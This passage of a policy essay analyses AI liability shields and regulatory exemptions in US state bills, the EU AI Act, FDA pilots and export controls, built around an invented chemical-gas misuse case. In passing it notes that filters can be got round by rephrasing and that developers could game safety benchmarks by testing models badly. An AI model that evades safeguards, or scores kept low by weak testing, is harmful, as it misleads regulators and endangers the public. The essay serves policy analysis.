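The developer in the invented case needs neither clause, because Texas prohibits systems intentionally designed to encourage violence and this developer had no such aim. The law doesn't give private citizens a right to sue under it, but the families could still sue for ordinary negligence, because the defences apply only when the attorney general seeks penalties or an injunction.

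### The data-sheet bills

Three bills from early 2026 each create a new product liability claim against AI developers, then soften it with a rebuttable presumption that the product is not defective. They are SB 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026); H 792, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026); and HB 712, the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026). Vermont's bill calls the presumption a "safe harbor".

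To qualify for the presumption, a developer must document testing and auditing in line with industry best practices, reduce foreseeable risks "to the extent possible", and disclose those risks to deployers and consumers. Developers must take further steps for products that minors are likely to use. Deployers need only implement a reasonable risk management policy.

The Illinois and Vermont bills also require a data sheet covering intended uses, training data, known risks and the results of adversarial testing. Maryland's introduced text does not contain this requirement, although Fryc's survey attributes it to all three bills. Under the Illinois and Vermont bills, the developer must keep the sheet, give it to the attorney general on request, and include the information in the product's terms and conditions. Neither bill provides for redactions, so a developer might have to tell every customer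 which attacks had worked on its model.

The presumption would help a developer less than the term "safe harbor" suggests. To qualify, the developer would have to show that it had reduced every foreseeable risk as far as possible, which is more than reasonable care requires. It would therefore have to prove most of its case about its conduct before the court presumed anything in its favour.

The presumption also covers only the new claim that each bill creates. All three bills leave other product liability claims in place, and a claimant could bring one of those instead. A firm would therefore gain some protection from the new liability, but its existing liability would stay about the same.

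Maryland's trial lawyers supported the new claim but wanted to delete the presumption. The Maryland Association for Justice's testimony, *Civil Actions* (2026), objected that the presumption would shift the whole burden of proof to consumers, contrary to strict liability principles. This overstates the change, since HB 712 already requires the claimant to prove a lack of reasonable care and doesn't abolish strict liability claims. The association's stronger objection is that the presumption rewards best practices even when they fail to prevent harm, and that in a young industry the usual tests may miss serious dangers.

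In the invented case, the developer would probably lose the presumption because it left out a test that it had itself considered necessary. In a design case, all three bills require the claimant to prove that the developer *accounted for* foreseeable unintended uses, though the drafters presumably meant that it had failed to. The families could therefore use the developer's own protocol to prove that it had thought about chemical weapons, which should have counted in its favour.

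A worse problem with Illinois's text is that it makes a developer liable "only if" the claimant proves all three of careless design, careless warnings, and a broken express warranty that the claimant relied on. The people killed by the gas had never dealt with the developer or relied on any promise from it, so their families could not win under SB 3502 whether or not the presumption applied. Vermont's bill uses "or" instead of "and", so a claimant need not prove all three.

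None of the bills got far. Legilist's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) lists SB 3502 as in a Senate committee, and the latest date it gives is 18 February. Maryland's bill had a hearing on 25 February, the last step listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) records that the Vermont bill went to committee on 28 January. That bill lapsed when the state's two-year session ended in late May, an adjournment reported in Bradley's *Vermont legislature adjourns biennium after passing compromise education reform bill* (2026).

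### Illinois SB 3444

SB 3444 offered much stronger protection, but only for "critical harms". These had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

These limits produce strange results. The gas attack qualifies, but the developer would have had no shield if the man had killed 150 people with an ordinary bomb. It would also have had no shield if the gas had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, so it could owe damages for that smaller gas attack but nothing for the larger one.

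A developer that skipped the chemical weapons test could lose its protection from liability, because the bill required it to have "adhered to" its protocol before release. This was the best part of the condition, since publishing a protocol without following it was not enough. However, the bill required only a high-level summary of testing procedures, so a developer that had promised "appropriate testing" could have skipped the test and kept its protection. Specific promises were therefore riskier for developers than vague ones. Developers could also redact parts of the protocol to protect trade secrets.

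The developer in the invented case had promised that specific test, so it would look for another way to qualify. The Illinois General Assembly's text contained several:

- The publication and adherence requirements did not apply if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. The staff's assumption about the previous version is an argument for exactly this, and the families would have to contest whether it was reasonable.
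- Agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements was enough for a developer with a broadly similar protocol, whether or not it ran the test.
- A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify through an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agreement had to let the government release information about evaluations of publicly released models, but the models did not have to pass.
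- Compliance with another state's similar framework counted as well. This route would probably fail if the other state, like California, required the developer to follow its published framework.

Some developers might have qualified through the federal route. In May 2026, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentioned testing agreements between the US government's AI evaluation centre and Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, though it is unclear whether those agreements would have met all of the Illinois terms. A developer using this route had to certify its agreement to the attorney general. The bill made a false certification a violation but set no penalty for it.

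If one of these routes worked, the families would have to rely on the exclusion for intentional or reckless harm. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Staff who honestly believed the old results still held were careless, perhaps very careless, but probably not reckless. An internal message warning that the new model was much better at chemistry would change that. It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to a developer using the EU or federal route, because such a developer is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which contains the exclusion. A court would probably not read this as protecting reckless developers, but the drafters should have made that explicit.

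#### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI publicly supported SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

Anthropic's head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, answered that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the exemption, which covered only certain catastrophes and excluded reckless conduct. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, made the objection more precisely when he told Munis that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events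 in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, criticised the exclusion. She said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that it would be very hard to prove that a developer caused harm intentionally. Her comparison assumes that courts would treat releasing a frontier model as highly dangerous, which they have not settled. But SB 3444 requires at least recklessness for liability, so it also protects developers more than ordinary negligence law does.

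Only the access argument could justify a shield in principle, if fear of mistaken judgments were keeping useful products off the market. OpenAI offered no evidence of this, and developers were already releasing frontier models in Illinois without a shield.

OpenAI disowned the safe harbour in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer, speaking for OpenAI, said the company had backed SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety, and had been "silent" on the safe harbour. Transformer points out that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

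Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The bill didn't require any developer to publish a protocol; publishing one was only a way to qualify for the liability shield. Without the shield, hardly anything would have remained to coordinate, so a company that wanted transparency without protection from liability would have needed a different bill.

Illinois passed SB 315, which both companies endorsed. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains, to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement takes effect in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

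Under SB 315, the state could penalise the developer in the invented case for breaking its own framework. The families would gain no new right to sue, but they would keep their ordinary claim and could cite the broken commitment as evidence. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action on SB 3444 since it returned to committee in May, but the General Assembly's term runs until January 2027, so the bill is still formally pending.

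### Certification in exchange for protection

Ball proposed a more demanding trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private organisations to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to have one of these organisations certify and regularly audit it. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

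The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The certifier could withdraw a developer's certificate for non-compliance, and the government could withdraw the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

Ball mainly argues that courts are a poor place to make safety rules for a general-purpose technology. Judges and juries decide one case at a time, after the harm has occurred, and may reach different results in different states. A developer cannot foresee everything its users will do, and it may not learn what counts as reasonable care until it has lost a lawsuit. Private bodies could publish technical standards in advance and revise them faster than a legislature.

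The focus on misuse fits this argument. The developer is usually the obvious party to hold responsible when a model causes harm in its intended use, but the developer's share of the blame is much less certain when a user commits a crime, because the user is also at fault. Since Ball's shield is limited to misuse, it would not cover a disaster that a model caused on its own, whereas SB 3444 would have covered some such disasters.

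But a developer's precautions also matter a great deal when someone misuses its model. The man in the invented case was willing to commit murder and has no money to compensate anyone, so the threat of a lawsuit would not have stopped him. The developer could have tested the model and blocked the dangerous answers. Exempting the developer because someone else is more to blame removes the threat of liability from the party most likely to respond to it.

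Ball could reply that the certifier's audits would replace that incentive. They might for omissions that an audit catches, such as a test missing from the records. An auditor who found the gap before the attack would have made the developer run the test or risk losing its certificate. If nobody noticed, the developer would probably keep its immunity, because a mistaken assumption about an old test looks like ordinary negligence. The families would then get nothing from the developer, even though it had broken its own safety rules.

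Weil's complaint about the weak requirement in SB 3444 applies much less to Ball's plan, in which an outsider checks the developer before any harm occurs. But Ball's protection is broader in one respect, because it has no minimum number of victims. It would therefore also remove claims over fraud, stalking and other everyday misuse, where developers can easily afford to pay. How well this trade of liability protection for outside checks works depends on the certifiers, whom the developers would choose and pay.

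California dropped the immunity from SB 813, its own version of this trade. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the signed law as a framework for independent assessments. In the invented case, an audit that recorded the missing test might be the families' most useful document. A developer that foresees this could ask for a narrower audit or go without one, since SB 813 offers little reward for taking the risk.

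### The record in product and security law

American product law has long addressed whether a firm that met a safety standard can be liable when its product hurts someone. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the usual answer in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Compliance with an applicable safety statute or regulation is relevant to whether a product is defective, but a court can still find it defective. A product that breaks such a rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce.

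Violation and compliance are treated differently because safety regulations usually set a minimum. Falling below it is a failure, but a firm that meets it may still have ignored a cheap precaution. The commentary to section 4 accepts that compliance can occasionally settle the matter, when the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in the case, and the court is confident that experts produced it through a full and fair process.

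Judged by these criteria, neither the protocol in SB 3444 nor NIST's framework resembles the detailed federal rule that might justify treating compliance as conclusive. The protocol might be recent and address chemical weapons, but the developer would have written it alone. NIST's framework came from a public process, but it does not specify which tests a frontier model has to pass before release.

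Michigan went further with a 1995 law on medicines, which exempted a drug maker from liability if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug and the company had followed the terms of the approval. This condition was far stricter than any in the AI bills, because the FDA reviews evidence from clinical trials before a drug goes on sale. A company lost this protection if it had bribed an official or withheld information that would have changed the FDA's decision.

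The exception for withheld information proved hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that claimants could not rely on it unless the FDA itself had found fraud, because otherwise state courts would second-guess a federal agency's dealings with companies. Another appeals court disagreed two years later, and the Supreme Court split evenly on the question in 2008. Michigan repealed the shield in 2023.

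The federal route in SB 3444 could have had a similar problem. The bill did not say that a developer would lose the exemption for hiding a dangerous result from the agency evaluating its model. Even if it had, a court might have ruled that only the agency could decide whether the developer had misled it. A drafter could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to give the same information to a state official, who could then withdraw the exemption.

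Michigan's experience provides little evidence about whether the shield made drugs more or less safe. Manufacturers design and test drugs for the whole country, and Michigan has about 3% of the US population, so the shield barely changed their total exposure to liability. Comparing drug safety before and after 1995, or before and after the repeal, would not isolate the shield's effect. Its clearest effect was that Michigan patients lost claims that people in other states could still bring.

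The same would be true of a shield in Illinois, which has a little under 4% of the US population. A developer releasing one model nationwide would still face lawsuits from victims in other states, so the shield would neither greatly weaken its incentives nor give it much reason to improve its testing. Both effects would grow if many states copied the shield.

Ohio's cybersecurity defence, enacted in 2018, is a better model for drafters. A firm that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defence to tort claims alleging that it failed to use reasonable security. The firm must prove that it created, maintained and *complied with* a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The programme must suit the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data. When a framework changes, the firm has a year to conform to the new version.

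In the invented case, a defence like this would make the skipped test the main issue at trial, because the developer would have to prove that it followed its programme and the missing test would make that difficult. Ohio's law has no equivalent of SB 3444's alternative routes, which let a developer sign an agreement instead of doing the work.

It is unknown whether the defence has made Ohio firms more secure, because no published study appears to have compared breaches or security spending in Ohio with those in similar states before and after 2018. Counting firms with written programmes would not answer the question, because of the selection effect and paper compliance.

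The AI provisions have produced even less evidence. Texas's defence has been in force for eleven months, Colorado's never took effect, and legislatures didn't pass the others. SB 813 is too recent to have changed anyone's behaviour.

### When liability is the main safeguard

A liability shield removes more protection when little else constrains the firm. The US administration argued in October 2026 that liability is the main safeguard against harm from AI. If that is right, the condition attached to a shield has to prevent nearly all the harm that lawsuits would have prevented. In the earlier three-level example, a shield at the middle level raised the total cost from 10 to 12 for a firm that would otherwise pay for all the harm. If that firm could meet the condition through paperwork alone and no mandate required care, it would take none, and the total cost would be 20.

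SB 3444's liability shield would have ended once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. This order is backwards, because the shield would have applied while federal law offered no substitute for lawsuits and ended once it did. A safer clause would start the protection only when a mandatory regime is in operation and someone can enforce it.

State mandates now give developers some incentive to prevent harm, but the penalties are small compared with the harms in question. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, while the smallest property loss that SB 3444 counted as a critical harm was $1 billion. A developer deciding whether to delay a profitable release for another month of testing may care much more about a lawsuit than a fine.

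Liability is a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns, as the earlier model showed. This problem now matters less for the largest developers at the lower end of SB 3444's range. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. At $10 million per death, compensation for the 150 victims would be $1.5 billion, less than 0.2% of that valuation. A developer of this size could pay, so the prospect of paying can influence what it does before release.

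For harms that really could bankrupt a developer, a legislature can limit liability instead of removing it entirely. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents in the United States, requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and limits their liability only above the combined amount. A similar AI law could keep developers liable for the first several billion dollars of harm and limit any protection to losses beyond that.

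## Exemptions from approval, inspection and duplicate rules

A liability shield takes effect after someone is hurt. Other exemptions take effect earlier by letting a firm sell a product without an outside review, skip an inspection, or answer to one regulator instead of two. The firm saves time and fees, but the regulator loses information it could have used before any harm occurred.

The usual justification is that reviewers are scarce. Suppose inspectors can examine 120 of 200 products a year, and 20 of the 200 are dangerous. If inspectors choose at random and recognise every dangerous product they examine, they find 12 on average. If the law exempts 80 products, inspectors can examine all of the other 120. They then find 18 dangerous products if only 2 of the exempt products are dangerous, but only 6 if firms have gamed the condition and 14 of the exempt products are dangerous. The exemption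 helps only if the exempt products are safer than average and the regulator keeps the reviewers it has freed.

### Lighter routes to market in the EU

The EU AI Act treats some AI systems as "high-risk", including systems that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that no public authority evaluates and authorises these systems before sale. Instead, as under EU product safety law, the provider (the firm that develops the system) completes an assessment against the legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself, so the exemptions reduce a review that was already limited.

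These exemptions have no effect yet, because the high-risk duties have not started. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as toys.

#### Standards in place of proof

Under Article 40 of the Act, a system built to a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has reviewed and accepted a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The provider doesn't have to argue separately that, for example, its training data are good enough. An authority can still show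 that the system breaks the law, but it starts with a reference to a standard and may never see the provider's reasoning.

The standards are late. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were originally due to finish them by April 2025, a deadline later moved to August 2026, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. Only one of the main standards, EN 18286, appears to have reached the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable. The risk management standard was still a draft in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists a publication date of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard.

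EN 18286 covers quality management, which Article 17 requires. But the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which address topics such as risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity. On that wording, a firm that follows EN 18286 may have a sound process for developing AI, but it gets no presumption that the resulting system is accurate or secure.

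The standards bodies have also temporarily shortened their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a standard can skip its final vote if the consultation on it goes well, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. A firm could therefore hold a presumption of conformity under a text with known, uncorrected faults. Without the change, firms would probably have waited longer for a standard, and each would have interpreted the law for itself in the meantime. The drafter of an exemption could reduce the risk by making the presumption expire when the corrected version appears.

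#### Skipping the outside assessor

The Act can require an outside body to assess biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions. Article 43(1) lets the provider assess the system itself if it has applied harmonised standards, or fallback specifications from the Commission, to all the relevant requirements. If the standards don't exist or the provider has followed only part of them, it needs the outside assessor. Because most of the standards are missing, a provider that wanted to complete its assessment early could not use this exemption in December 2026.

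The argument for Article 43(1) is that a good standard settles the difficult questions in advance, so making every firm wait for an assessor would add delay and little safety. But a standard only describes what a firm should test, and can't show whether the firm ran the tests honestly. In the earlier model of paper compliance, the assessor was part of *q*, the chance that somebody notices faking. Without the assessor, *q* depends on national authorities that see the technical file only if they ask for it, usually after the system is on sale.

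Supporters can answer that the penalty is high, since a provider that breaks its duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A high penalty allows *q* to be lower, but not zero. The exemption would be easier to defend if authorities had to draw a random sample of self-assessed biometric files each year.

#### Leaving the high-risk class

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk at all, even though it belongs to a listed use. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm, and it must do one of four kinds of work:

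- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

A tool that converts CVs into a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants could not, because it profiles people and the Act always treats profiling systems in the listed areas as high-risk.

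This exemption is closer to a rule about scope than to a reward for safety, since eligibility depends on what the system does. However, the provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and it has a reason to describe an influential tool as merely preparatory. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but nobody has to approve the decision.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The Digital Policy Alert entry on the May 2026 agreement between Parliament and Council shows that legislators kept a duty to register. They were right to keep it, because registration is a small burden compared with the high-risk duties, and without it an authority would not know which firms had exempted themselves. The authority could still demand the documents, but only after learning about the system from someone else.

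The boundary is also still unclear. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission published draft guidelines on classification only in July 2026. A firm that can't tell whether its tool is preparatory will tend to choose the answer that makes compliance cheaper.

#### What signing the code of practice gains

Developers of general-purpose models can instead follow the EU's code of practice. Doing so gives them no presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The main benefit is fewer requests from the Commission's AI Office for information and model access. The Commission expects a developer outside the code to explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code, according to guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under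 the code into account when it sets a fine.

The code has its own exemption. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators for a new model, but Kodama and Chen note that signatories can skip this step if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Office then gets no outside opinion on the models that the developer considers unremarkable. Illinois's SB 3444 had a similar clause, and the invented developer in the gas case would have relied on it.

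A company gets the lighter treatment for signing, before it has shown that it keeps its promises. This is tolerable because the benefit is small. The Office can still ask a signatory for information, evaluate its models and, since August 2026, fine it.

### Trusting a firm or a plan

US law normally requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a medical device before sale if it carries more than a low risk. Each review takes time, so this rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker updates every few weeks. In July 2017 the FDA announced a pilot to test whether it could assess the company instead of each product.

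#### The FDA's precertification pilot

More than 100 companies applied, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency wanted to assess whether a company was organised to produce good software reliably, and it judged this under five headings: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". FDA staff visited the companies to learn what evidence they could use for each heading, such as how a company handled complaints or how quickly it fixed faults.

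Under the plan, a precertified company could have launched lower-risk software without any FDA review and received a faster review for riskier software. In return, it would have shared data with the FDA on how its products performed in use.

The FDA could not waive the legal requirement for a review, so no participant could skip one. From 2019 the agency ran its streamlined process alongside the normal one, using past applications and a few live ones, to see whether the two led to the same result. Pear's app for treating insomnia, which the FDA cleared in March 2020, went through both.

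The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), gave two reasons: the agency could not make participants supply information beyond what the law already required, and it had too few suitable products to test the approach. The report concluded that such a system would need new legislation. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had questioned the pilot's legal authority as early as 2018.

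So the pilot never tested its central idea, that companies with good scores make safer software. Even with full legal powers, a pilot of nine companies could hardly have tested it. Suppose that 1% of an excellent company's products are dangerous, compared with 5% of an average company's, and that each of the nine launches two products. The chance that none of the 18 products is dangerous is 83% if all nine companies are excellent and still 40% if all nine are average, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the companies were excellent. The idea would be even harder to test in frontier AI, because there are only a few leading developers and each releases a small number of major models a year.

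A company can also change while its certificate stays the same. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, less than seven months after the pilot ended. A regulator that had accepted Pear's promise to monitor its products in place of a review might have ended up with neither the review nor the monitoring.

#### Change plans for AI medical devices

Congress took a narrower approach in December 2022, when it wrote "predetermined change control plans" into law. Suppose a company makes AI software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke, and expects to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. With its original application, the company can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each one, the score an update must reach and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company doesn't have to apply again before releasing an update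 that passes those tests. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

Under a change plan, the FDA approves in advance the test that each update must pass, though it no longer sees the results before release. Under precertification, it would have approved an organisation and relied on it to choose good tests later. A change plan also makes it easier to prove that a company broke its promise, because an inspector can compare the company's records with the agreed score, whereas whether a company has a "proactive culture" is a matter of opinion.

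The plan covers only changes that the company can describe in advance, which some developers will find too restrictive. Many small updates could also add up to a device that the FDA would not have authorised. The law partly addresses this by requiring a competitor that seeks clearance based on equivalence to an existing product to compare its own with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later update. A drafter could also require the original company to test every update against that version.

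A plan of this type would suit a frontier developer's routine updates to a released model, but it would work much less well for a new generation of models, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

#### SB 1047's limited duty exemption

Under early drafts of California's SB 1047, developers would have made that discovery in advance. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, the first version called for a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. Later drafts called the resulting relief a "limited duty exemption". Developers could claim it before training if they could reasonably rule out such capabilities with a margin for safety, or after training based on tests. They would certify this to a new state office under penalty of perjury and avoid most of the bill's duties, such as writing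 a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down.

This condition directly addressed the danger, unlike the document requirements in most of the AI bills. But if the developer's forecast was wrong, the state would have had a certificate for the dangerous model and no safety protocol. The drafts also let a developer qualify by showing that its model would do no better on relevant benchmarks than a model already accepted as safe. That rewards low scores, which a developer can get by testing its model badly.

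Industry critics objected that nobody could honestly swear that a model had no hazardous capability. If so, the exemption would have been more useless than harmful, since developers who couldn't claim it would still have had the ordinary duties. Legislators removed it before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

#### Export licences for vetted data centres

US export controls offer a version of firm-level trust that is easier to check. Companies normally need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to many countries. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a "validated end user" status for data centres abroad. An approved data centre could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it met security and customer-screening requirements, sent regular reports and accepted on-site reviews. The department would have examined the facility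 as a whole instead of individual shipments.

An inspector can count chips and check who has access to a building, so this status depends less on judgements about culture. The weak point is remote use, because a data centre can keep every chip in its racks and still rent computing power to a customer who could not legally buy the chips. The customer screening was meant to prevent that, but shipping records would not show if it had failed.

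The scheme's current status is unclear. A January 2025 rule split it into two grades, but in May 2025 the department said it would rescind that rule and not enforce it. The department has since handled large deals case by case. In November 2025, for example, it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. It isn't clear that any data centre was using the general exemption in December 2026.

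### Deemed compliance with another rule

Developers of frontier models now face overlapping state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, and that a possible federal bill is drawing on them. A developer whose model causes a serious incident could soon have to report it to three states, and perhaps to the federal government, while its engineers are trying to contain it.

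Each of the three enacted state laws provides for this by letting a developer comply with a designated federal rule instead of some or all of the state's own requirements. The table compares California's SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack), New York's RAISE Act as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
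|---|---|---|---|
| State duties covered | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The Act, to the extent the developer meets the federal standard |
| State deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| How a federal rule is designated | Office of Emergency Services *may* do so by regulation | Office in the Department of Financial Services *may* do so by regulation | Emergency management agency *must* list qualifying rules on its website |
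| Federal rule must require outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| State gets copies of federal incident reports | Not required | Required, at the same time | Not required |
| Developer breaks the federal rule | Violation of state law | Violation of state law | Violation of state law |
| Federal rule designated by December 2026 | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

In all three states, the federal rule's reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. One federal rule would therefore remove the duplication only if it matched the strictest state's requirements. A federal deadline of ten days, for example, would probably satisfy California but not New York or Illinois, so a developer would still have to report sooner to those two states.

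#### What the states would stop seeing

California could lose the most information in exchange for a small saving in paperwork. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If California designated a federal rule and every large developer reported under it instead, the office might have few incidents left to summarise. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send it their federal reports at the same time. Sending a copy takes almost no effort, so other states have little reason to leave this requirement out.

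The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls Illinois's clause broader than its counterparts because the federal rule must also match the state on catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer that meets the federal standard then counts as complying "with this Act". Read literally, that could include the Act's whistleblower protections, even though a federal rule can qualify without any. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering only the corresponding requirements. The words "to the extent that" support this narrower reading, but listing the covered sections would have removed the doubt.

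#### Breaking the federal rule

A developer that wants to use any of these clauses must declare its intention to the state. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also violates state law, so the state can act even if the federal agency won't. This is a much better design than SB 3444's EU route, in which a developer only had to agree to be bound.

It also creates a risk for developers. All three states can designate a guidance document, which need not be binding under federal law. If a developer declares that it intends to follow voluntary federal guidance, state law would then require it to do so. If the guidance were stricter than state law, the developer would have been safer following state law. However, developers can revoke their declarations, and none of the clauses sets a notice period.

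Illinois's Act makes any failure to meet the designated federal standard a violation, but it fines large developers only for listed failures, such as missing an incident report, omitting the audit or breaking their own safety framework. A developer that broke a federal testing rule with no Illinois equivalent might therefore violate the Act without facing a fine. The problem is smaller in California and New York, where the clauses cover only incident reports and large developers can be fined for failing to make them.

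#### Whether the June 2026 scheme could qualify

The nearest federal candidate comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Wilson Sonsini describes the order as consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary engagement.

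Early access would probably meet California's and New York's requirement that the federal document be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Being voluntary would not rule it out, since guidance can qualify. But both states also require a federal standard for reporting incidents, and testing a model before release does not cover what goes wrong afterwards. Illinois also requires the federal document to mandate independent audits, which a voluntary testing scheme does not do.

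States could not easily check the details of the federal AI testing framework. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was withholding information about it. A state agency would struggle to justify designating a document it could not read.

The scheme may already work as an informal exemption. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let them return on 1 July. A developer might therefore offer early access hoping to avoid similar treatment. If so, neither the burden nor the condition is written down, and outsiders cannot judge whether the arrangement makes anyone safer.

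#### The EU's version for regulated products

Under the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Commission decides in advance which duties overlap with other laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out a new Article 2(13), which covers high-risk AI in products such as toys and lifts that already have their own safety laws. Those laws can replace specific AI Act duties where they offer equal or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems, duties and conditions.

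This approach takes more work than a general equivalence clause, but it makes the regulator compare the two laws one duty at a time. A toy safety law might match the AI Act on physical injury but have no comparable rule on the quality of training data. The Commission could then remove the AI Act's duty on injury and keep its duty on training data. It would also have to check that the product regulator can examine the AI, because two laws can contain equivalent requirements even when only one of the authorities has staff who can test a model.

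## Writing the standard a firm must meet

A legislature must write the condition for an exemption, whichever burden the exemption lifts. The condition can require a particular technique, a measured result, a published plan or a management process. The table shows how a legislature might word each type for a frontier developer whose model could help someone make a toxic gas, as in the invented case.

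| Condition | What a drafter might write | How a developer could meet it without lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The developer runs a filter that blocks answers about making toxic gases | Install a filter that users can get round by rephrasing the question |
| Measured result | In a set test, people using the model do at most 10% better at planning a gas attack than people with only the internet | Recruit people who are bad at questioning the model |
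| Published plan | The developer publishes a plan for testing chemical misuse and follows it | Promise only what it already does |
| Management process | The developer maintains a programme to identify, measure and manage the risk of chemical misuse | Hold the meetings, record the risk and release the model anyway |

A standard can require a firm to have a filter or to achieve a measured result. A checker can confirm fairly easily that a filter exists, but the filter may have little effect on whether anyone gets hurt. A measured result is much more closely related to the harm but much harder to verify. Economists have studied how both kinds of condition worked in other fields.

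### Requiring a technique: encryption and data breaches

US states require firms to tell people when their personal data leaks. By the end of 2008 all but eight states had such a law. Many of these laws exempted firms from the duty to notify if they had used a particular technique, encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with a key or password can read it.

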